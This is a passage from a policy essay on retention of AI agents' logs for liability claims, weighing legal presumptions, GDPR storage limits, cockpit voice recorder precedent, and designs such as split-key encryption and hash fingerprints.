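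*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and doesn't require any particular recordkeeping procedure. The department also disclaims any role as a general regulator of AI. Prosecutors may give credit to a program that takes AI risk seriously even if it fails to prevent a crime, and weak controls don't by themselves prove criminal intent under most statutes. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself create criminal liability. Nothing in the memo lets a jury presume the clinic's guilt because its logs are missing.

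The memo gives injured people no rights, and the department may revise it, but it could still affect civil cases indirectly. A company that reads the memo and keeps zero data retention for its payment agents will find it harder to say that it never considered whether to keep logs, though a documented privacy reason may justify that choice. Robinson lists retention choices made to comply with privacy law among the points to watch.

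### How a presumption changes the incentive to delete

The usual alternative is a fixed retention period, which doesn't help people who discover the harm after the period ends. If harms take 180 days on average to discover, with the exponential pattern used earlier, a six-month minimum leaves 37% of victims without a log. A presumption can still help those people years later. It can also lead companies to keep logs longer without anyone setting a retention period for them.

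Suppose that ten of the million payments a seller's agents make each month lead to claims of $5,000 each, and that a complete log would show the seller to be at fault in six. If the seller keeps the log, it pays $30,000. If it deletes the log and the claimants bear the burden of proof, it may pay nothing, saving up to $30,000. If a presumption applies and the seller has no other way to rebut it, the seller pays all ten claims, or $50,000, which is $20,000 more than if it had kept the log.

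The seller can then work out how long the logs are worth keeping. The chance that a claim surfaces on any given day falls as the logs get older. When a month's logs are R days old, keeping them for one more day saves the seller about

$20,000 × (1/180) × exp(−R/180)

which is $111 a day at first and less each day after that. If storing and protecting those logs, including the risk of a breach, costs $10 a day, the seller should keep them for about 433 days. At $50 a day it should keep them for about 144. Logs of drafted emails, which hardly ever lead to a claim, aren't worth keeping at any price. A single statutory period for all logs would treat the emails and the payments alike.

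These figures assume that every victim sues. If only one in five does, the saving starts at $22 a day. The seller then keeps the logs for 144 days if keeping them costs $10 a day, and deletes them immediately if it costs $50. So a presumption gives sellers the least incentive to keep logs where losses are small or victims don't know that an agent was involved. The timber supplier with one unpaid invoice may be such a victim. A fixed retention period would preserve the log even when nobody is likely to sue. It would also help people who aren't suing, such as a regulator trying to find out how often an agent fails.

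A presumption can't recover the missing facts either. In the example, the seller pays $20,000 on four claims it should have won. A presumption also can't help a claimant who has too little evidence to start a case. In the EU, the claim must be plausible before a court orders any disclosure, and the claimant often needs the log to make it plausible.

Honest companies can fairly object that the seller that deletes payment logs after 30 days to protect its customers' bank details would pay those four claims just as a seller with something to hide would. The court in *Residential Funding* reasoned that the party responsible for the uncertainty should bear it, even without bad motives. That reasoning is less persuasive when the law required the company to delete the logs than when the company could have protected privacy in some other way.

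The hospital cases offer a compromise, in which the presumption applies only if the record was important and the company had no good excuse for its absence. A lawmaker who adopted it for agents would need to add a condition that those cases didn't need, denying the presumption to someone who knows about a loss on day 5 but waits to complain until day 31, when the log has gone.

Small deployers are a harder problem. It mostly doesn't arise under the Product Liability Directive, which targets manufacturers, so a five-person clinic that buys an appointment agent isn't normally liable. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If a receptionist at the clinic builds the agent from a general-purpose model and a few connected tools, the clinic may be the manufacturer, with a 30-day log retention window that nobody there chose.

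The directive makes one concession to small companies by letting a larger manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product agree by contract not to recover its losses from that firm. Such an agreement doesn't reduce the injured person's claim, because no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes them. If the model was defective, the clinic could sue its maker for a share of the damages, but it would need the log to show the defect.

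Rebutting a presumption also costs money. Providence Hospital did it with its surviving records and several medical experts, but a small clinic has neither the records nor the budget for experts. The companies best able to bear the risk are usually the ones that set the default retention period, since they can change it for every customer at once and spread the cost across all of them. A presumption against whoever controlled the retention setting in practice would spare a clinic that had no setting to change, but not one that had the setting and never checked it.

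## Privacy objections to long retention, and designs that answer them

If minimum retention periods and presumptions push companies to keep agents' logs for years, most of the people named in those logs will gain nothing from it, because only a tiny share of the logs will ever matter to a claim. The rest still contain names, emails and bank details.

### The case for early deletion

The strongest objection comes from data protection law. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers information about identifiable people. Under Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, a principle known as storage limitation. According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, the company must then erase the data without waiting for a request, and must document its storage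 periods or the criteria for setting them. It also can't keep data as a precaution for unspecified future purposes, and keeping logs in case somebody sues one day looks a lot like such a precaution.

Article 17 of the GDPR lets individuals demand erasure, for example when the company no longer needs their data. A clerk at the timber supplier whose name and phone number are in the building firm's log could use this right. The US has no general federal equivalent, but California's privacy law bars businesses from keeping personal information longer than their stated purpose reasonably requires.

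The GDPR lets companies keep some evidence despite an erasure request. The right to erasure doesn't apply where a company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, so a minimum retention rule in EU or national law would override the request. Nor does it apply where the data is necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", and the text doesn't specify whose claims. *The principle of retention limitation*, from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), quotes guidelines under which a company with a general need to keep records for legal purposes should settle its legal basis at the start and tell people how long it will keep the records.

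A seller could therefore probably justify keeping records of changed bank details for two years if its complaint file shows that customers often claim late, but it could hardly justify keeping every drafted email that long. Article 18 lets a person who needs their data for a legal claim require a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. But they have to ask before the deletion, so this doesn't help with harms that surface afterward.

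Companies find it hard to decide how long to keep data. The GDPR doesn't define when a purpose is complete (IAPP, *Looking to Canada for input on the GDPR's data retention requirements*). When Europe's data protection authorities checked how companies handle erasure, retention periods were one of the recurring difficulties they found (European Data Protection Board, 2026).

A second objection is that stored logs can be breached, and a breach of agents' logs can be more dangerous than a breach of chats. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, needs its owner's account credentials to act for them, and Pirch and colleagues warn that sensitive data may appear in intermediate messages that the user never sees. They also count more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, 46 of them critical or high-severity. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found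 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had exposed more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, in a database open to the internet.

Some of this risk fades as a log ages. A password that a firm changes every 90 days is useless to somebody who steals a two-year-old log, but a tenant's passport number may stay valid for ten years. Software can remove passwords and keys before it stores a log, since investigators rarely need them. Removing account numbers, however, would destroy the evidence in the invoice case.

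Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia by reading her searches. Agents' logs are probably easier to trace to a person, because they contain file names, appointments and delivery addresses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites research on re-identification attacks in its discussion of the privacy risks of logging user data. The EDPB reports that some companies responded to erasure requests by anonymising the data ineffectively instead of deleting it.

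Removing identities from logs can also remove the evidence, so a company that keeps logs for accountability has to keep them identifiable and protect people by restricting who can read them.

People may also speak less freely if they expect somebody to read the record, as OpenAI argued in court about ordinary chats. A developer whose manager can read every prompt may stop asking the agent basic questions, or switch to a personal account that the employer doesn't log, which leaves less evidence. The objection applies mainly to records of conversation, because a record that an agent changed a file at 3:12 p.m. reveals little about what anyone was thinking.

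Cost is the weakest objection to long retention, at least for text logs. If a coding session produces a two-megabyte log and storage costs about two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping that log for 700 days costs roughly a tenth of a cent, or about $900 for a million sessions. Screenshots take up far more space. The larger costs are securing the logs, answering people's requests for their data, and paying lawyers to review the logs in a dispute.

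### Cockpit voice recorders

People in aviation have argued about the same trade-off since the 1960s. A cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation, radio calls, and sounds such as alarms and engine noise. When it is full, it overwrites the oldest audio. The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes, and the US minimum later rose to two hours.

Two hours of cockpit audio is usually enough after a crash, because the voice recorder loses power and stops. It may be too little when the plane lands safely and nobody realises how serious the event was. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft on the ground before climbing away. The recorder overwrote the audio of the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was.

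The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, therefore had no direct evidence of what the pilots had seen or decided. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, describes the case in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The NTSB had listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and had investigated at least 14 more by January 2024.

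Even immediate notice may not save a recording. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after takeoff from Portland, and everyone on board knew at once. Someone could have stopped the recorder after landing by pulling its circuit breaker, but nobody did. A maintenance team went to get it at about the two-hour mark, too late to save the audio, according to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024). The NTSB (2025) called for better airline procedures as well as 25-hour recorders. So far the FAA has only recommended the procedures, in a nonbinding safety alert from July. *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026) advises airlines to put the circuit-breaker instruction in their manuals.

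The 25-hour minimum is binding for airliners built since May 16, 2025, and a 2024 act of Congress requires airlines to refit their existing aircraft by May 16, 2030, according to FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. The minimum also covers smaller and private aircraft that must carry a recorder if they are built from February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight.

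When regulators first proposed cockpit voice recorders in 1963, the pilots' union ALPA feared for its members' privacy and worried that employers would use the recordings to discipline them, according to ALPA's *Committee Corner*. Sixty years later, 37 of the 114 comments on the 25-hour proposal raised privacy concerns. Some predicted that pilots would censor themselves, which could cause accidents because crews depend on talking openly. Three commenters pointed out that 25 hours would also capture earlier flights unrelated to the incident.

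The FAA replied that its regulations already bar it from using recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences, and decided that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns. It also acknowledged that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, which leaves the 1963 worry about employers largely unanswered.

Congress has also restricted the use of cockpit recordings in lawsuits. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a party normally can't obtain one in discovery. A judge may allow it only after reviewing the recording in private and finding that the party can't get a fair trial with the available transcript alone. The judge must then limit the recording's use to that case and seal it if it goes into evidence.

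A 25-hour recording would not help investigate a harm that surfaces after four months. The useful precedent is combining a longer default retention period, which doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time, with strict limits on who may use the recording.

### Why companies may record less

The law requires certain aircraft to carry a recorder, so an airline can't avoid the 25-hour rule by leaving it out. Companies that sell or use AI agents usually have more freedom over what they record. If a law told them to keep logs for two years without specifying what to record, and the logs mostly helped people suing them, the cheapest lawful response would be to record less. A seller could log "payment made" and leave out the email, the reasoning and the approval screen. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can already discourage companies from documenting incidents fully.

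A retention rule therefore needs a matching rule on what to record. For a coding agent, a reasonable minimum would include the following:

- the session's time and identifier, the exact model version, and the instructions in force;
- the files the agent read and changed, and the commands it ran;
- any approval, and who gave it;
- any warning the agent gave, and the user's response.

An auditor can partly check such a log against records the deployer doesn't control. For example, if the model provider bills for 212 calls and the log shows 190, somebody has to explain the difference.

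Aviation also encourages people to share information by protecting it. Under *49 USC 1114*, the NTSB may not disclose safety information that people volunteer outside an accident investigation if disclosure would discourage others from volunteering it. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that the FAA issued an order in October protecting certain safety information that industry groups share.

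Copying this without limits for agents would protect companies from claims by the people they injure. A narrower version could protect the report but not the evidence behind it. If the software supplier in the lettings example discovered that its agent had left access checks out of 40 pages, it could tell a regulator in confidence, and a court could still obtain the session logs.

### A short default with a trigger

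In the lettings example, the AI provider and the supplier had both deleted their logs of the coding session by day 90, and the attack happened on day 420. If either company had still had its log when the attack happened, it would have had a strong reason to save it. A retention period can therefore be useful even if it ends before the lawsuit on day 700.

Ezell and colleagues would keep logs for a short default period and extend it for an investigation. This design protects privacy best, because without an extension the logs are gone after day 90. It would have preserved nothing in this case, because nobody suspected a problem until the attack. A security scan in the first month might have triggered an extension, but the supplier would then presumably have fixed the page and prevented the harm. For this kind of flaw, an extension triggered in time would mostly preserve logs that nobody needs.

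Automated triggers also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The Alaska Airlines recording was lost even though everyone on board had noticed the problem.

Building a web page also isn't one of the riskier uses for which Ezell and colleagues would keep logs longer from the start. The danger came from what the page would later display. The supplier knew what that would be and the provider probably didn't, so the supplier was in a better position to choose the retention period.

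A provider could add a condition that the customer keep its own action records for a set time to the suggested eligibility rules for zero data retention. A supplier with zero data retention would then still have had action records to show on day 420.

### Keeping actions longer than words

A company could delete the conversation after 90 days but keep a record of the agent's actions for three years. This fits the GDPR's storage limitation principle well, because the principle ties each retention period to a purpose, and proving what an agent did requires less personal data than improving a product with users' conversations.

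For the bookkeeping agent, the action record would hold most of what the building firm needs, including the old and new account numbers, the payment and what the approval request displayed. It would help the lettings company much less. The code history already contains the faulty lines. On day 700 the action record would prove that the agent wrote them, which model it used and whether somebody approved the change, but it would not include the developer's request or any warning from the agent.

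Recording warnings and responses as actions would fix part of this. An entry might read "agent reported missing ownership check; user chose to continue". But somebody has to decide in advance which remarks count as warnings, and software that sorts the remarks will miss some warnings.

Meanwhile, the supplier's staff could read the action record for three years. Its tool calls may contain personal data, such as names, addresses or the text of an email. A command to test the page might include a real tenant's document number.

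### Encrypted logs and split keys

Encryption allows a company to keep the full text without letting its own staff browse it. The supplier's software encrypts each session with a new random key and splits that key into three shares. The supplier, the lettings company and an independent custodian, such as an escrow firm, each hold one. Opening the log requires any two shares.

The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and the software picks the random slope 4. It calculates

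f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 17)

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three shares are f(1) = 11, f(2) = 15 and f(3) = 2. Two points determine the line, so anyone with the first two shares can see that the slope is 4 and work back to f(0) = 7. Someone with only the first share learns nothing, because for every possible key there is a slope that would also give 11. Real systems use far larger numbers.

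The supplier deletes its readable copy on day 90. After the attack, the lettings company and the custodian can open the log even if the supplier refuses. On day 700 the court could read the developer's request, the agent's reply and any warning. As with cockpit recordings, the custodian could release the log only after a judge has reviewed it in private.

The design also answers the pilots' worry about employers better than the FAA did, because a manager at the supplier, acting alone, couldn't search a developer's old prompts. It simplifies deleting personal data from backups, which the EDPB found companies struggle to do. If the custodian and the lettings company destroy their key shares when the retention period ends, every backup becomes unreadable.

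Encryption can't make a log complete, because the supplier's software could leave entries out before encrypting the rest. Zhao's point about omitted actions therefore still applies. The supplier and the lettings company could also agree to open a log without telling the developer. When one customer complained, the supplier couldn't easily search old sessions for the same mistake, which would have helped customers who hadn't noticed it yet. Because the key still exists, the log generally counts as personal data under the GDPR, so the company still has to justify how long it keeps it.

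### Fingerprints and copies held by others

The fingerprints in Zhao's hash chain reveal changes to single entries, and the same method works for a whole file. On day 0 the supplier could send a fingerprint of the session's log to an outside timestamping service and keep the log itself. On day 700 an expert could recompute the fingerprint from any surviving copy. A match would show that nobody had edited the copy since day 0.

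A more elaborate version lets the supplier reveal one entry without the rest. The software fingerprints each entry, then fingerprints the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left. For a session with 1,024 entries, the supplier can prove an entry belongs to the log by producing it and ten fingerprints. It could show the court the exchange about the access check while hiding a different client's code. This would also help with the complaint that a longer cockpit recording captures unrelated flights.

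An outsider could guess a short entry such as "approved" by fingerprinting likely answers and comparing the results. Adding a random number to each entry before fingerprinting it prevents this, so the supplier can publish the fingerprints immediately without revealing the entries. But if the supplier deleted the only copy of the log on day 90, its fingerprints would prove on day 700 only that some log had existed.

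Copies held by other people protect against that. The developer's laptop had a transcript, and keeping it for three years would have preserved the whole exchange. But anyone with access to the laptop, including an attacker, could read it, and the developer might have reason to delete it. A fingerprint deposited on day 0 would reveal edits to the transcript but couldn't restore it if it were deleted.

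Giving copies to the people an agent might harm is much harder. On day 0 nobody knew which tenants would use the page, and the supplier had good reason not to send them its source code. The supplier could instead have given the lettings company a receipt listing the session identifier, the model version, the fingerprint and each log's expiry date. The receipt wouldn't have revealed the log's contents, but on day 420 the lettings company would have known which record to ask for and how long it had to ask. The tenants would have had no receipt and would have depended on the lettings company to act.

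### Combining the designs

None of these designs works well alone in the lettings example, but they fit together. The periods below are illustrative.

| Record of the coding session | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The supplier's staff | 90 days |
| Encrypted full text | Nobody without two of the three key shares | 3 years |
| Action record | The supplier's security staff | 3 years |
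| Fingerprint | Anyone, though it reveals no content | As long as the page is in use |
| Receipt | The lettings company | As long as it chooses |

With these records, the lettings company could have written to the supplier and the custodian on day 420, quoting the receipt, and both would have suspended deletion. On day 700 the court could have read the whole session and checked it against the fingerprint.

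Log retention is much easier to set up before an agent starts work, and a log can't be recovered once every copy is gone. In aviation, the FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new plane, compared with about $25,000 to buy one for an existing plane.

Three years is still too short for some software flaws. If agents' flaws lasted as long on average as the open-source vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, about 1,501 days, a three-year log would still exist in only 52% of cases. Keeping the encrypted copy for as long as the page is in use would cover most of the rest, but it could also mean storing a developer's conversations for ten years or more and relying on the custodian to keep them closed throughout.
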